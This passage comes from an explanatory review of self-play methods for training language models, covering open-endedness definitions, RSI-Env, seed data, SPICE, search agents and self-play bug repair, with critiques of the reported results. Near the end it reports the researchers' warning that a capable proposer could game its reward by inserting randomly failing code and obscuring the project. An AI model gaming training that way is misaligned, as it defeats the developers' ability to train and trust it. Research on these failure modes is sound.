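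He proposes training on many "language games", such as debate and negotiation, each with its own rules and scoring function. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for language as a whole. Another critic would choose which games to play, perhaps based on what the agent learned from them. Feedback can then be less precise, but this critic's choices still have to match the observer's aims. A closed system can reward an agent for getting a fact about the world right only if something in the system already contains or implies that fact.

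### Three requirements for self-play

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the idea of epiplexity to advise developers in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They consider a single model that proposes tasks, solves them and verifies the solutions. They argue that the model will keep improving only if its tasks contain more and more structure that it can learn, and they set out three requirements.

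The roles must be asymmetric. Writing and checking a task has to be easier than solving it, as with the two primes, so that a model can train a solver that is better than its own proposer and verifier. The improved solver then has to improve the proposer and verifier, or they will fall behind. For example, the model could take a good solution and write a new question that the solution answers. The difference in difficulty also has to suit the solver, because it learns little from a task far beyond its ability.

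*Capacity* must grow as the tasks become richer. A model of fixed size can store only a limited amount of structure, and a fixed limit on the length of its reasoning will cut off longer solutions. The researchers suggest adding weights between rounds, activating more of the existing ones, or allowing more computation per answer.

The system must also *seek outside information*. Liu and colleagues accept that without it, a loop can draw only on what the system already contains. They want the model to use its failures to decide what to look up, then write tasks that require the material it finds. They think a fixed collection of documents wouldn't be enough, because the material would be too hard for the model at first and routine later.

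To test the diagnosis, they estimated the epiplexity, or learnable structure, of coding tasks in Absolute Zero's format. Tasks that require writing a program from examples contained much more of this structure than tasks that require predicting an input or an output. As model size increased, the amount of structure extracted from the same data rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to memorisation.

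In a second experiment, they ran Absolute Zero's self-play for nine iterations with a model of 3 billion weights. The solver's rewards rose, but the estimated epiplexity jumped up and down:

| Task | Solver's reward, first → last | Lower epiplexity values | Higher epiplexity values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program | −0.30 → −0.15 | 76–77 (5 iterations) | 459–474 (4 iterations) |
| Find an input | 0.15 → 0.94 | 49–50 (5 iterations) | 163–183 (4 iterations) |
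| Predict the output | −0.04 → 0.32 | 45 (2 iterations) | 146–160 (7 iterations) |

The epiplexity values are in thousands of bits. Liu and colleagues take the fluctuation as evidence that rising rewards don't guarantee richer tasks. But the values cluster tightly around two levels for each type of task, so the fluctuation seems to come more from the measurement than from the tasks. The procedure trains a model on the data for several passes and takes the estimate from the pass with the lowest total description length. Estimates from later passes are higher, so a small change in the data could change which pass is selected and multiply the estimate.

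The experiments also don't test the three requirements, since no run adds any of them. They show that one existing method doesn't steadily increase one new measure, which the researchers say is not yet widely validated.

### A continuing sequence or merely a long one

A program could generate multiplication problems forever, with more digits each time. Once a solver has mastered the method, longer problems take more steps but give it nothing new to learn. Researchers call a process *open-ended* if it keeps producing something worth learning, and they have tried to define the term precisely.

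Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it from the viewpoint of an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be tasks, designs or versions of an agent. The observer studies the first t of them and predicts artifact number T, with an expected error of L(t, T). The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

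novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

learnability: for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

Novelty means that if the observer stops studying, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more artifacts always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random noise lacks novelty, because an observer soon learns the overall distribution and then has nothing more to learn. If somebody keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it lacks learnability, because the earlier channels do not help predict the next one.

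Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, as open-ended for human players, who could learn from its moves and still lose to later versions. They also discuss AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month because of limits in both the tasks and the size of its network, so they call it open-ended only over that period.

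*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) objects that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. A model might invent one imaginary religion after another, each building on the last. An observer could keep learning from them while the model's reward stayed the same.

Their definition concerns the environment and asks whether higher reward keeps requiring new information. They work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts θ about the environment. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ with which an agent could choose an action that earns ρ on average:

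B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with an expected reward of at least ρ

An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time. This can't happen with eight possible actions, because three bits are enough to identify any of them, however long the agent plays. Having infinitely many actions doesn't guarantee it. If the actions' average rewards are independent and share the same distribution, the bit-equivalent grows at most with the logarithm of time, which is about 20 bits after a million steps.

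Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes. It has infinitely many switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent turns on a finite set of switches at every step and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. Turning on an unfamiliar switch lowers the reward by 1 on average, but about 16% of switches have positive values. An agent that knows the values of a group of switches can turn on only the positive ones, which yields an average of about 0.083 per switch in the group. It therefore has to learn about 12 more switches for each additional unit of reward, and there are always more to learn. A version in which the reward can only be 0 or 1 is also open-ended, because each step closer to certain success takes more information.

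This definition better captures the need for continued learning, but so far it covers only bandit problems. It also measures information in the classical way, which doesn't count what an agent gains by computing. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so on a strict reading an agent that has the rules needs no further information, and the game isn't open-ended. Hughes and colleagues would still call it open-ended, because human observers keep learning from the play. A definition suited to self-play on mathematics or code would probably have to require improvement and assume a limit on the learner's computing power.

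### When the system chooses what to improve

Most of the systems described so far have a fixed goal, such as writing coding tasks of the right difficulty. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which an agent may also have to decide what to improve. The name refers to recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system carries out the next round of improvement. The agent can retrain its model or rewrite its harness, the surrounding software that contains its prompts, tools and memory. A separate controller, which the agent can't edit, holds the private evaluations. It checks that each new version runs but doesn't require it to be better.

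Three settings differ in how much guidance the agent gets. *Open-General* leaves the direction of improvement to the agent. *Capability-Directed* names a broad area, such as reasoning, but provides no benchmark. *Benchmark-Guided* names a test and returns scores on it. Each run allows ten rounds of up to three hours, starting from Qwen3.8-27B with a very simple harness. In the runs below, each accepted version took over the work of improving itself. The four tests cover difficult science questions, competition mathematics, command-line tasks and short factual questions, and the scores are percentages:

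| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Chosen by the agent | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Using tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

The agent that chose its own goal improved by 8 points on science questions, a considerable gain without benchmark scores to guide it. In mathematics, it got only three more answers right out of 90. It got worse on the other two tests, and every other run also got worse on at least one test. The run meant to improve tool use had the largest gain in mathematics, while the reasoning run did not improve in mathematics at all. Each goal had only one run, so chance may explain some of these differences.

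Evidence of repeated improvement is limited. The agent with an open goal made one accepted change to its harness in 29 hours and never changed its weights. The knowledge run had two accepted changes, and its score on factual questions rose from 82% to 85% and then 88%. Naming a benchmark raised the score on command-line tasks to 18.0% but lowered the score on factual questions to 77.2%.

Qu and colleagues also had stronger models from OpenAI improve the system, but these didn't reliably make it better. With an open goal, GPT-6 Astra raised the science score to 70.7% and the mathematics score to 60.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol lowered them to 60.6% and 36.7%.

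RSI-Env's agents have access to a network, software libraries and training services, so it isn't a closed loop. Its experiments are about who sets the direction, and they don't show how much of the improvement would remain without those resources.

### How much outside signal is enough?

None of the work discussed here measures the minimum rate of outside signal that a loop needs to keep improving. Zenil's condition on the sum of outside shares applies to an idealised model, and the experiment with 5% fresh code tested a single percentage. Wang and colleagues come somewhat closer. After their loop had stopped, they added outside mathematics questions without the answers, which the model had to work out and check itself. This raised the average score from 53.6 to 55.7. But this was a second phase of training on a pool of questions, so it doesn't show what steady supply would have prevented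 the loop from stalling.

A direct test would run the same loop with, say, 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 outside answers per round, for long enough to see which versions keep improving. The number needed would probably differ between subjects, and it is also unclear how to measure outside input. Lean's check of a proof adds no information in the classical sense, because the axioms already determine the verdict, yet a theorem prover may need thousands of such checks per round.

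## Do seed examples and pretraining count as external grounding?

A training run that receives no outside answers still begins with things people supplied. Absolute Zero and EvoEnv both start from a pretrained model and at least one human-written example, though they use their examples very differently.

### One triplet and ten environments

Absolute Zero's only seed is a triplet whose program returns its input unchanged. The system shows it to the base model when the buffer is empty. Before the first weight update, the model then writes its own triplets until the buffer holds 256. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without a seed, and that they included one to show that developers can fill the buffer from existing data. Their ablations don't include a run without the seed, but the claim is plausible because the triplet shows little more than the format.

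People wrote the prompts, which contain more guidance than the seed and which the system uses for the whole run. For induction tasks, they described the proposer's inputs and message as an IQ test, asked for inputs that cover everything the program can do, and gave a sample input with a person's name, age and city.

Zhao and colleagues also tried filling the buffer with programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model's early programming scores were higher than in the usual run but levelled off at about the same point, and its mathematics scores were lower. The researchers suggest that tasks a model writes itself may suit it better. They give no figures for this trial.

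EvoEnv's ten seeds are complete environments. Shi and colleagues adapted four from a competitive-programming archive and wrote the other six. They chose the set to cover different algorithms and scoring methods.

| | Absolute Zero | EvoEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A program, an input and an output | Working environments with four kinds of scorer: exact match, item by item, partial credit, and any valid answer |
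| Subject | None | Sorting, arrays, graphs, counting, optimisation, recurrences and a number game |
| Difficulty | Trivial | Adjustable, for example by the length of a list or the range of its values |
| Use after the start | Gives way to triplets the model has written | Stays in the solver's training pool and in the prompts for new environments |
| Trial with other seeds | LeetCode programs | None |

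EvoEnv's ten seeds probably stay in use for a long time. The system must keep the originals at a fifth or more of the active pool, so if all ten are still present when the pool exceeds 46 environments, it can't retire any of them. The run that admitted 840 programs averaged 8.4 per step, so its pool probably passed 46 before the first scheduled retirements at step 10. The seeds may therefore have kept giving the solver human-written problems and scorers throughout the run.

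The ten seed examples determined the subject matter less than one might expect. Only two of them involve number theory or arithmetic with remainders, yet number theory appears in most of the generated environments. Shi and colleagues compared the topic labels of some generated environments with those of the nearest seed, on a scale where 0 means identical labels and 1 means none in common. An environment about prime numbers from the first training step scored 0.73, and one from step 60 scored 0.61. The weights had hardly changed by the first step, so the prime-number material must have come mostly from pretraining.

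The researchers conclude that ten seeds are enough, and their results support this for the ten they used. Because every run used the same ten, the results don't show whether two would have been enough or whether a different ten would have produced different results.

### Adding a few thousand human examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested human examples more directly in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, using R-Few, a modified version of R-Zero. They drew a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

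The proposer sees between zero and five of the human examples before it writes a question. The solver trains on both the human examples and the generated questions, but only on those it gets right 30% to 70% of the time. The answers to generated questions still come from a majority vote, as in R-Zero. The human examples come with stored answers that the policy can't change, and the reward formula gives these examples extra weight.

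The averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning were:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did slightly better with a twentieth of the human data than General-Reasoner did with all of it, but the smaller model remained well behind. R-Zero, which used none of these examples, had already produced 6.3 points of the smaller model's 8.8-point gain and 3.8 points of the larger model's 6.8-point gain.

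The difference between R-Zero and R-Few overstates what the examples contributed, because R-Few also changes the training method. It first trains the proposer to follow the required format, and it selects the solver's questions differently. With the larger model, R-Zero's mathematics average was 67.6 and R-Few's was 71.0. Removing either change lowered R-Few's average to 69.1, and leaving the proposer untrained lowered it to 68.0. (The paper's text gives this last drop as 1.9 points, but its table shows 3.0.) None of these ablations removes only the human examples. The two versions of R-Few are easier to compare because they differ only in the amount of human data. About 9,300 additional examples raised the average by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

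Seed examples may improve stability more than scores. In R-Zero, a measure of the variety of word pairs in the generated questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later rose only as the questions became much longer, and longer text naturally contains more different pairs. R-Few's questions kept roughly the same length and variety during its 100 solver steps, although its other changes to the method may have helped.

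Yu and colleagues also drew the human examples from one subject at a time and tested the resulting models on MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many fields. Examples from a subject tended to help most with that subject, and mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects. So the content of the examples matters as well as their format, and developers can use a small set to steer what a self-play system learns.

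### How much depends on the starting model

Even at 1,000 tokens each, 11,600 examples would come to less than a millionth of the 18 trillion tokens that the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives for the general Qwen2.5 models. Absolute Zero starts from one of these models, but its best 7B result started from Qwen2.5-Coder. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder's coding dataset has over 5.5 trillion tokens from public code repositories and web pages related to code. The general model was also trained on coding data from the Coder project, so comparing the two can't show how a model trained on no code would do, only how more code compares with less.

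Before self-play, the 7B Coder model's average mathematics score was 3.6 points below the general model's, and afterwards it was 0.7 above. Zhao and colleagues infer that coding skill may amplify reasoning gains. But one more correct answer on one year's 30 AIME questions would add almost 0.6 points to this average, so the two models finished about level. Most of the Coder model's larger gain reflects its lower start. In programming, it began 4.6 points ahead and finished 6.4 ahead, so self-play preserved the advantage it had from pretraining.

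Llama-3.1 8B gained much less from Absolute Zero than the Qwen models did. Absolute Zero's self-play raised Llama's overall score by 3.2 points and the general Qwen2.5 7B's by 7.0. SimpleRL, which trains on mathematics problems that people collected, raised them by 4.5 and 6.5. Llama gained less from both methods, but the gap was larger with self-play. One possible explanation is that a weaker base model also writes less useful tasks, though two models are too few to establish this.

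### Does pretraining count?

If the base model contributes this much, the label "zero data" can seem misleading. In pretraining, the model learned from explanations, exercises and programs that people wrote. One of the tasks Absolute Zero's model wrote for itself computes the area of a triangle with Heron's formula, which the model didn't discover through self-play. Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero, which started from random weights rather than a pretrained model.

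The label "zero" can be defended on the grounds that it describes only the training that follows pretraining. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it meant that reinforcement learning began directly from a base model, without worked solutions to imitate. Zhao and colleagues call their setting "absolute" zero because it also leaves out external questions and answers. Yang and colleagues also leave pretraining out of their classification.

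A further argument is that seed examples and pretraining are fixed at the start, so they can't correct mistakes as learning proceeds. Suppose a model learned from ordinary arithmetic in its pretraining data that 2.5 rounds to 3, and therefore predicts that Python's `round(2.5)` returns 3. Running the code reveals the mistake, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number and returns 2.

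The four tests give different results for the three kinds of input:

| Test | EvoEnv's seed environments | R-Few's human examples | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | People | People, through a web collection | An algorithm, using text mostly written by people |
| Independence | Yes, because the scorers are fixed | Yes, for the stored answers | No, because training changes them |
| Information | Yes, when a scorer corrects the solver | Yes, when the solver doesn't know the answer | Nothing beyond what the model already holds |
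| Contact | Yes, if a sandbox counts as outside | No | No |

Absolute Zero's seed triplet meets the origin test but provides almost no information. Pretraining also meets only the origin test, though it is by far the largest human contribution. It determines how much information the weights contain about a target at the start, and by the data processing inequality, a closed loop can't increase that amount. Pretraining is therefore a source of knowledge but not an outside check on later learning. "Zero data" is a defensible description of the self-play stage, but it is misleading when someone cites the results as evidence that a model can learn to reason without human data.

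A frozen copy of the starting model is a partial exception. EvoEnv penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference copy, and Language Self-Play uses a frozen copy as a judge. Because training can't change it, the copy may retain something the policy has forgotten, so it can counteract some damage. But it also retains any mistakes the starting model made, such as predicting that `round(2.5)` returns 3.

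### Self-play from random weights

The clearest way to find out what pretraining contributes would be to leave it out. Absolute Zero couldn't simply start from random weights, because an untrained network would almost never write a Python program that runs. Even if it were given valid tasks, it would almost always answer them incorrectly, so the rewards would contain hardly any information about how to improve. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by changing the programming language and the learning task.

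Their system has two small networks, a generator and a learner, that both start from random weights. The generator writes a program, a simple machine runs it, and the learner practises predicting each byte (a number from 0 to 255) of the output from the bytes before it. The machine is a universal Turing machine, so with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation. Its eight instructions let it move along a row of cells, add or subtract one, repeat a loop, and read or write a byte. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error. The learner gets a training signal from every byte, however poor its predictions are.

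One generated program is `+[.++]`. The first plus sign changes a cell from 0 to 1. The loop then writes out the cell's value, adds 2, and repeats until the value is 0. Values wrap around to 0 after 255, but this cell's value is always odd, so it never reaches 0. The output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the machine reaches its limit.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can always make its output harder by adding random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. They chose this reward instead:

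reward = |g · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's output, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_past is its weights halfway back through training. P scales each weight's share as the training algorithm does. The reward is high when the output would change the learner's weights substantially along the line they have been moving along.

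Suppose the learner has only two weights, P makes no difference, and θ_past − θ_now is (0.2, 0). A sequence the learner has mastered has a gradient near (0, 0), so it earns almost no reward. Random bytes might have a gradient of (0, 5), which is large but unrelated to earlier learning, so they earn no reward. A sequence that builds on what the learner knows might have a gradient of (3, 1) and earn a reward of 0.6.

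The researchers trained models with fewer than 25 million weights on up to 34 billion generated tokens. They then measured how well the learners predicted natural data on which they had never trained. For each kind of data, they fitted the loss L to the amount of computation C:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

E is the level that the loss approaches, and b determines how quickly it gets there. The exponents b were:

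| Data | Self-play | Published results for training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small colour images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C programs | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

For web text, ten times as much computation leaves 10^(−0.123), or about 75%, of the gap between the loss and E. It's remarkable that a model that has never seen English gets better at predicting it so regularly. However, the exponents are rough, since the one for images fell from 0.145 to 0.066 when the researchers arranged the bytes of the same images in a different order.

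The exponents also don't show how good the predictions are, because self-play may approach a much higher E than training on real text. In tests of the reward, learners with 1 million weights needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of web text, compared with 8 bits for random guessing. That is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes. Choosing at random among 26 letters and a space would take only 4.75 bits per character. These small learners had found some regularities in text but were far from able to write English.

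Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two things a model learns from natural data. One is general structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, which programs can also produce. The other is what they call contingent information, such as the spelling of English words or facts about a particular world. Self-play supplies only general structure, and they expect E to stay high without the contingent information. They therefore don't propose self-play as a replacement for natural data.

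The evidence that the learners acquired general structure is fairly strong. Given enough examples in the prompt, they could reverse strings and look up pairs almost perfectly without further training, and they began to add pairs of numbers correctly. Learners trained on randomly chosen programs in the same language showed little of this ability, and their predictions of natural data improved much more slowly. By round 512, the generator had found programs for Fibonacci-like and geometric sequences, while a sample of 164 million random programs contained neither. Random grammars, a hand-designed source of data, still gave better results than self-play on text and code, but self-play did better on images, music and speech.

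Starting from a self-play model also shortened later training on natural data. A model with 24.4 million weights needed 320 million tokens instead of 496 million on audio, and 421 million instead of 588 million on images. These figures exclude the self-play itself, and much of the advantage in loss had disappeared by the end of training.

The experiment is an imperfect control for Absolute Zero. It shows that self-play can start without pretraining, but its largest model has less than 1/280 as many parameters as Absolute Zero's 7B models and predicts bytes instead of solving stated problems. Nobody has yet shown that such a model could develop into one that reasons about Python programs.

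People still made many of the choices. They designed the machine and the networks and added ten shortcut instructions for common operations. They also chose the reward after trying several at small scale. Their published results compare the rewards using losses measured mostly on natural data.

Natural data also influenced training because Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and two other settings by the loss on web text and DNA. They acknowledge this as a limited leak. It conveys very little information, since a choice among 1,000 combinations of settings carries at most about 10 bits. But the settings can still greatly affect the result, and the researchers warn that poor ones could have prevented the regular improvement they found.

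## Do documents and code repositories count as external grounding?

Pretraining gives a model many facts about the world, such as the Moon's diameter, but it ends before self-play begins. Some systems therefore have the model read documents or code during self-play and write its tasks from them.

### Questions from a hidden document

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta in which one model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a document passage of up to about 6,000 tokens, writes a question and takes the reference answer from the passage. The question either offers four options or asks for a short answer, such as a number or a phrase. The solver sees only the question, and a fixed rule compares its answer with the reference.

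SPICE's proposer takes reference answers from a passage, so it doesn't need a vote among the solver's outputs to supply them, as R-Zero does. It can write questions that are hard for the solver and still have a reference answer, which stays the same even if the solver consistently gives a different one.

In an overview of *SPICE*, its first author shows two questions that the proposer generated from the same document. At step 50, the question was the diameter of the Moon, which is 3,475 km. By step 480, the question was about an alien moon of the same size that orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The task was to find the distance to the star. The Sun is about 1,392,000 km across, so the answer is 374,000 × 1,392,000 ÷ 3,475, or about 150 million km. The first question only requires recalling a fact, but the second also requires working out a proportion.

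Questions become harder because of the proposer's reward. If p is the share of the solver's eight answers that match the reference, a valid question earns:

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

This gives 1 for four matches, 0.82 for two, 0.37 for one and 0.04 for none. A question with the wrong format earns −0.1.

A question only has to be correctly formatted to count as valid. The proposer is prompted to test its own question, but no separate step confirms that the passage contains the answer. The overview's claim that grounding removes invented answers is too strong, because the proposer can still misread the passage. The later Moon question also depends more on the proposer's own reasoning than the earlier one. The reward doesn't reliably detect bad questions either. If a question has four options and the solver can only guess, the proposer still receives about 0.68 on average.

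Liu and colleagues trained four base models on 20,000 documents, half about mathematics and half about general subjects. They ran the other methods themselves and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks and four general ones:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
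| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| Questions from a fixed 32B model | 43.0 | 45.6 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE scored highest with every model, beating the next best method by 1.9 to 3.5 points. But unlike R-Zero and Absolute Zero, it also trained the models on the general subjects that four of the benchmarks test.

A more direct comparison used SPICE's own method with and without documents. Qwen3-4B reached 43.9% with them and 40.7% without. The reward formula mattered at least as much as the documents, although the overview calls grounding the decisive factor. Replacing SPICE's formula with Absolute Zero's lowered the score from 44.9% to 40.7%.

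### Rereading what the model has already read

SPICE's first author describes its documents as a pretraining corpus that stands in for the internet. The base models may therefore have already trained on many of them, and it isn't obvious what using them again adds.

A model doesn't retain everything it reads, so a passage in the prompt can give the proposer details that its weights have lost or can't reliably reproduce. Because these details enter from outside the weights in every round, the data processing inequality no longer rules out a gain in information. Even a document the model has already read can pass the information test if the solver's weights don't currently contain the answer.

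The format of a question affects how much the solver can learn about a forgotten or unfamiliar fact. Suppose the answer is a surname that the solver would never produce. On a free-form question, all eight of its answers are wrong, so it learns nothing. If the surname is one of four options, the solver will sometimes choose it by chance, and training can then make that choice more likely. Free-form questions therefore mostly strengthen knowledge and reasoning that the solver already shows sometimes.

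Training on documents written after pretraining would separate the effect of new information from the effect of rereading. The first author suggests connecting the proposer to a search engine, so that a model whose pretraining ended in 2025 could write questions from documents published in 2026. SPICE used a fixed collection. The overview also infers from the lack of a plateau that the collection, rather than the training loop, limits improvement. But 640 steps with 128 documents each use every document only about four times, which is too few to find either limit.

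### Documents the solver has to find

A search agent is allowed to look things up, so its tasks test whether it can find and combine information. The documents also form part of the execution context, and different queries return different text.

Three systems for training such agents leave progressively more of the task to the proposer. The first is Search Self-Play, which *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes as an early attempt from 2025. Search Self-Play draws an answer from a prepared set, and the proposer then searches for evidence and writes a question that leads to that answer. This fixes the answer before the model does anything, but limits the tasks to the answers in the set.

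Dr. Zero lets the proposer search freely and choose both question and answer. According to *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it rewards the proposer for difficulty. If k of the solver's n answers are right, the proposer receives a reward of (n − k) ÷ (n − 1), or nothing if all or none are right. With eight answers, the reward is 1 for one right answer and 0.57 for four. Dr. Zero also groups questions by how many hops, or steps from one fact to another, they require, and compares each reward only with others in the same group. This gives a fairer comparison than mixing easy and hard types, and the proposer doesn't have to write several questions for each prompt.

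Zhang and colleagues compared Dr. Zero with Search-R1, which trains on an existing set of questions and answers. With Qwen3-4B, Dr. Zero averaged 35.0 across seven question-answering benchmarks and Search-R1 averaged 34.2. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 39.3 and 34.7. With an instruction-tuned 4B model, both averaged 38.0. Dr. Zero thus replaced the prepared questions with documents and a search engine without lowering the average score.

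The paper's own system, π-Play, scores higher with the same documents by keeping the record of how the proposer built each question. A teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the solver, receives this record and guides the solver's choice of each token. This raised the average score to 35.7 for the 4B model, 40.0 for the 8B model and 39.6 for the instruction-tuned 4B model.

A success rate doesn't show whether a question needs several searches. A proposer might read about a bridge, then its architect, then the architect's birthplace, but ask only when the bridge opened, which a single document can answer. SearchMaster makes the proposer write out a chain of evidence across documents before it writes the question, and answering the question has to require the whole chain. A frozen copy of the initial model then checks that the documents support the answer.

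SearchMaster also has the same frozen model try each question without tools and discards any it can answer, whereas SPICE needs questions that its solver can at least sometimes answer from memory. SearchMaster's filter deals directly with material the model absorbed in pretraining, but it tests the initial model's knowledge, not the current solver's.

For tasks that the solver sometimes gets right, SearchMaster bases the proposer's reward on the smallest number of different searches in any successful attempt, h:

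reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × min(h ÷ 10, 1)

If three attempts succeed after 3, 7 and 9 searches, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The reward is based on the quickest success because it shows that a shortcut exists. A further penalty applies when an agent opens more than 1.5 documents per search. Without this penalty, both roles gradually opened more documents and searched less. In a sample of late attempts where the agent opened documents at least twice as often as it searched, 56.3% of the extra openings were of documents it had already seen.

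Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on tasks from 1,280 starting documents in a local collection of about 15 million. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult search questions with its own separate collection, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1 |
| Self-play rewarded by success rate | 45.2 |
| With evidence chains | 53.3 |
| With evidence chains and the reward for search depth | 57.7 |
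| With the penalty for opening documents as well | 60.2 |

Ordinary self-play over the documents produced half of the gain, and the controls produced the rest. The average score on five live-web benchmarks rose by about 10 points, both for this model and for one with 27 billion parameters, so the search habits carried over to documents outside the training collection.

Another model, GLM-5, judged 10,000 tasks from each version of the proposer. It found that 24.2% of the untrained proposer's tasks needed several documents. Asking for an evidence chain raised this to 45.6%, and training raised it to 78.6%. Of the trained proposer's tasks, 15.0% could still be answered with a single lookup, and 6.4% gave away the answer or lacked support in the documents.

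### Bugs in real repositories

Unlike a document, software can be run. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one model to break real software and repair it. They compare earlier self-play on code to a person who learns only by using a Python interpreter, and who could master the language but would never encounter the knowledge in real projects.

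Each task starts from a repository, a project's collection of code and related files, in a sandbox with the software it depends on already installed. The proposer explores it, finds out how to run the tests, and produces a bug. The work divides as follows:

| The repository supplies | The model makes |
|---|---|
| Working code, installed dependencies and a record of past changes | A patch that breaks the code |
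| Test files | A selection of tests, a script to run them and a program to read the results |
| The original version, which proves that a repair exists | A second patch that weakens the tests and hides the bug |
| | Attempted repairs, some of which become new bugs |

The system then runs the tests to check whether the bug is valid. The selected tests must pass on the original code, some must fail after the change, and weakening the tests must make some failures disappear. The system also restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file wasn't part of the bug, and the system rejects the proposal.

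The solver gets the broken code and the parts of the tests that the proposer removed, which show what the repaired program should do. It doesn't get a written description of the bug. After the solver finishes its repair, the system restores the original test files and runs them, so editing the tests doesn't help. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. A failed repair may become the starting point for another task.

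The reward depends on tests that came with the project, because every test file the model selects must exist in the original repository. The paper stresses that the method needs no information about existing tests, but this means only that nobody has to tell the model where they are or how to run them.

Wei and colleagues started from a version of Code World Model, a Meta model with 32 billion weights, that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. The self-play model also stayed ahead of a comparison model trained on the same repositories with prepared problem descriptions and tests. Its skill carried over to a different kind of instruction, since the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and self-play never did.

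SWE-bench Verified has since proved faulty. As Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret. They affect the comparison between the two training methods less, because both runs started from the same model and faced the same problems. Self-play was also ahead on SWE-bench Pro, which the audit didn't cover.

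How the proposer used the repository also mattered. When prompted only to introduce bugs, the proposer made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from them. Removing whole pieces of code worked better, and combining removals with reversals of past changes worked best. By contrast, rewarding the proposer for bugs of the right difficulty was hardly better than rewarding it for any valid bug.

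Wei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable proposer could defeat this kind of training. It could add code that fails at random, at whatever rate earns the most reward, and make the project too hard to read for the solver to find the cause. The original tests would still run, but the solver would have nothing to learn. A more limited proposer could keep to one kind of problem and make it longer whenever the solver improved. The researchers recommend drawing tasks from large and varied collections of real material, and stopping self-play before the proposer finds such strategies.

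### Do self-made bugs resemble real ones?

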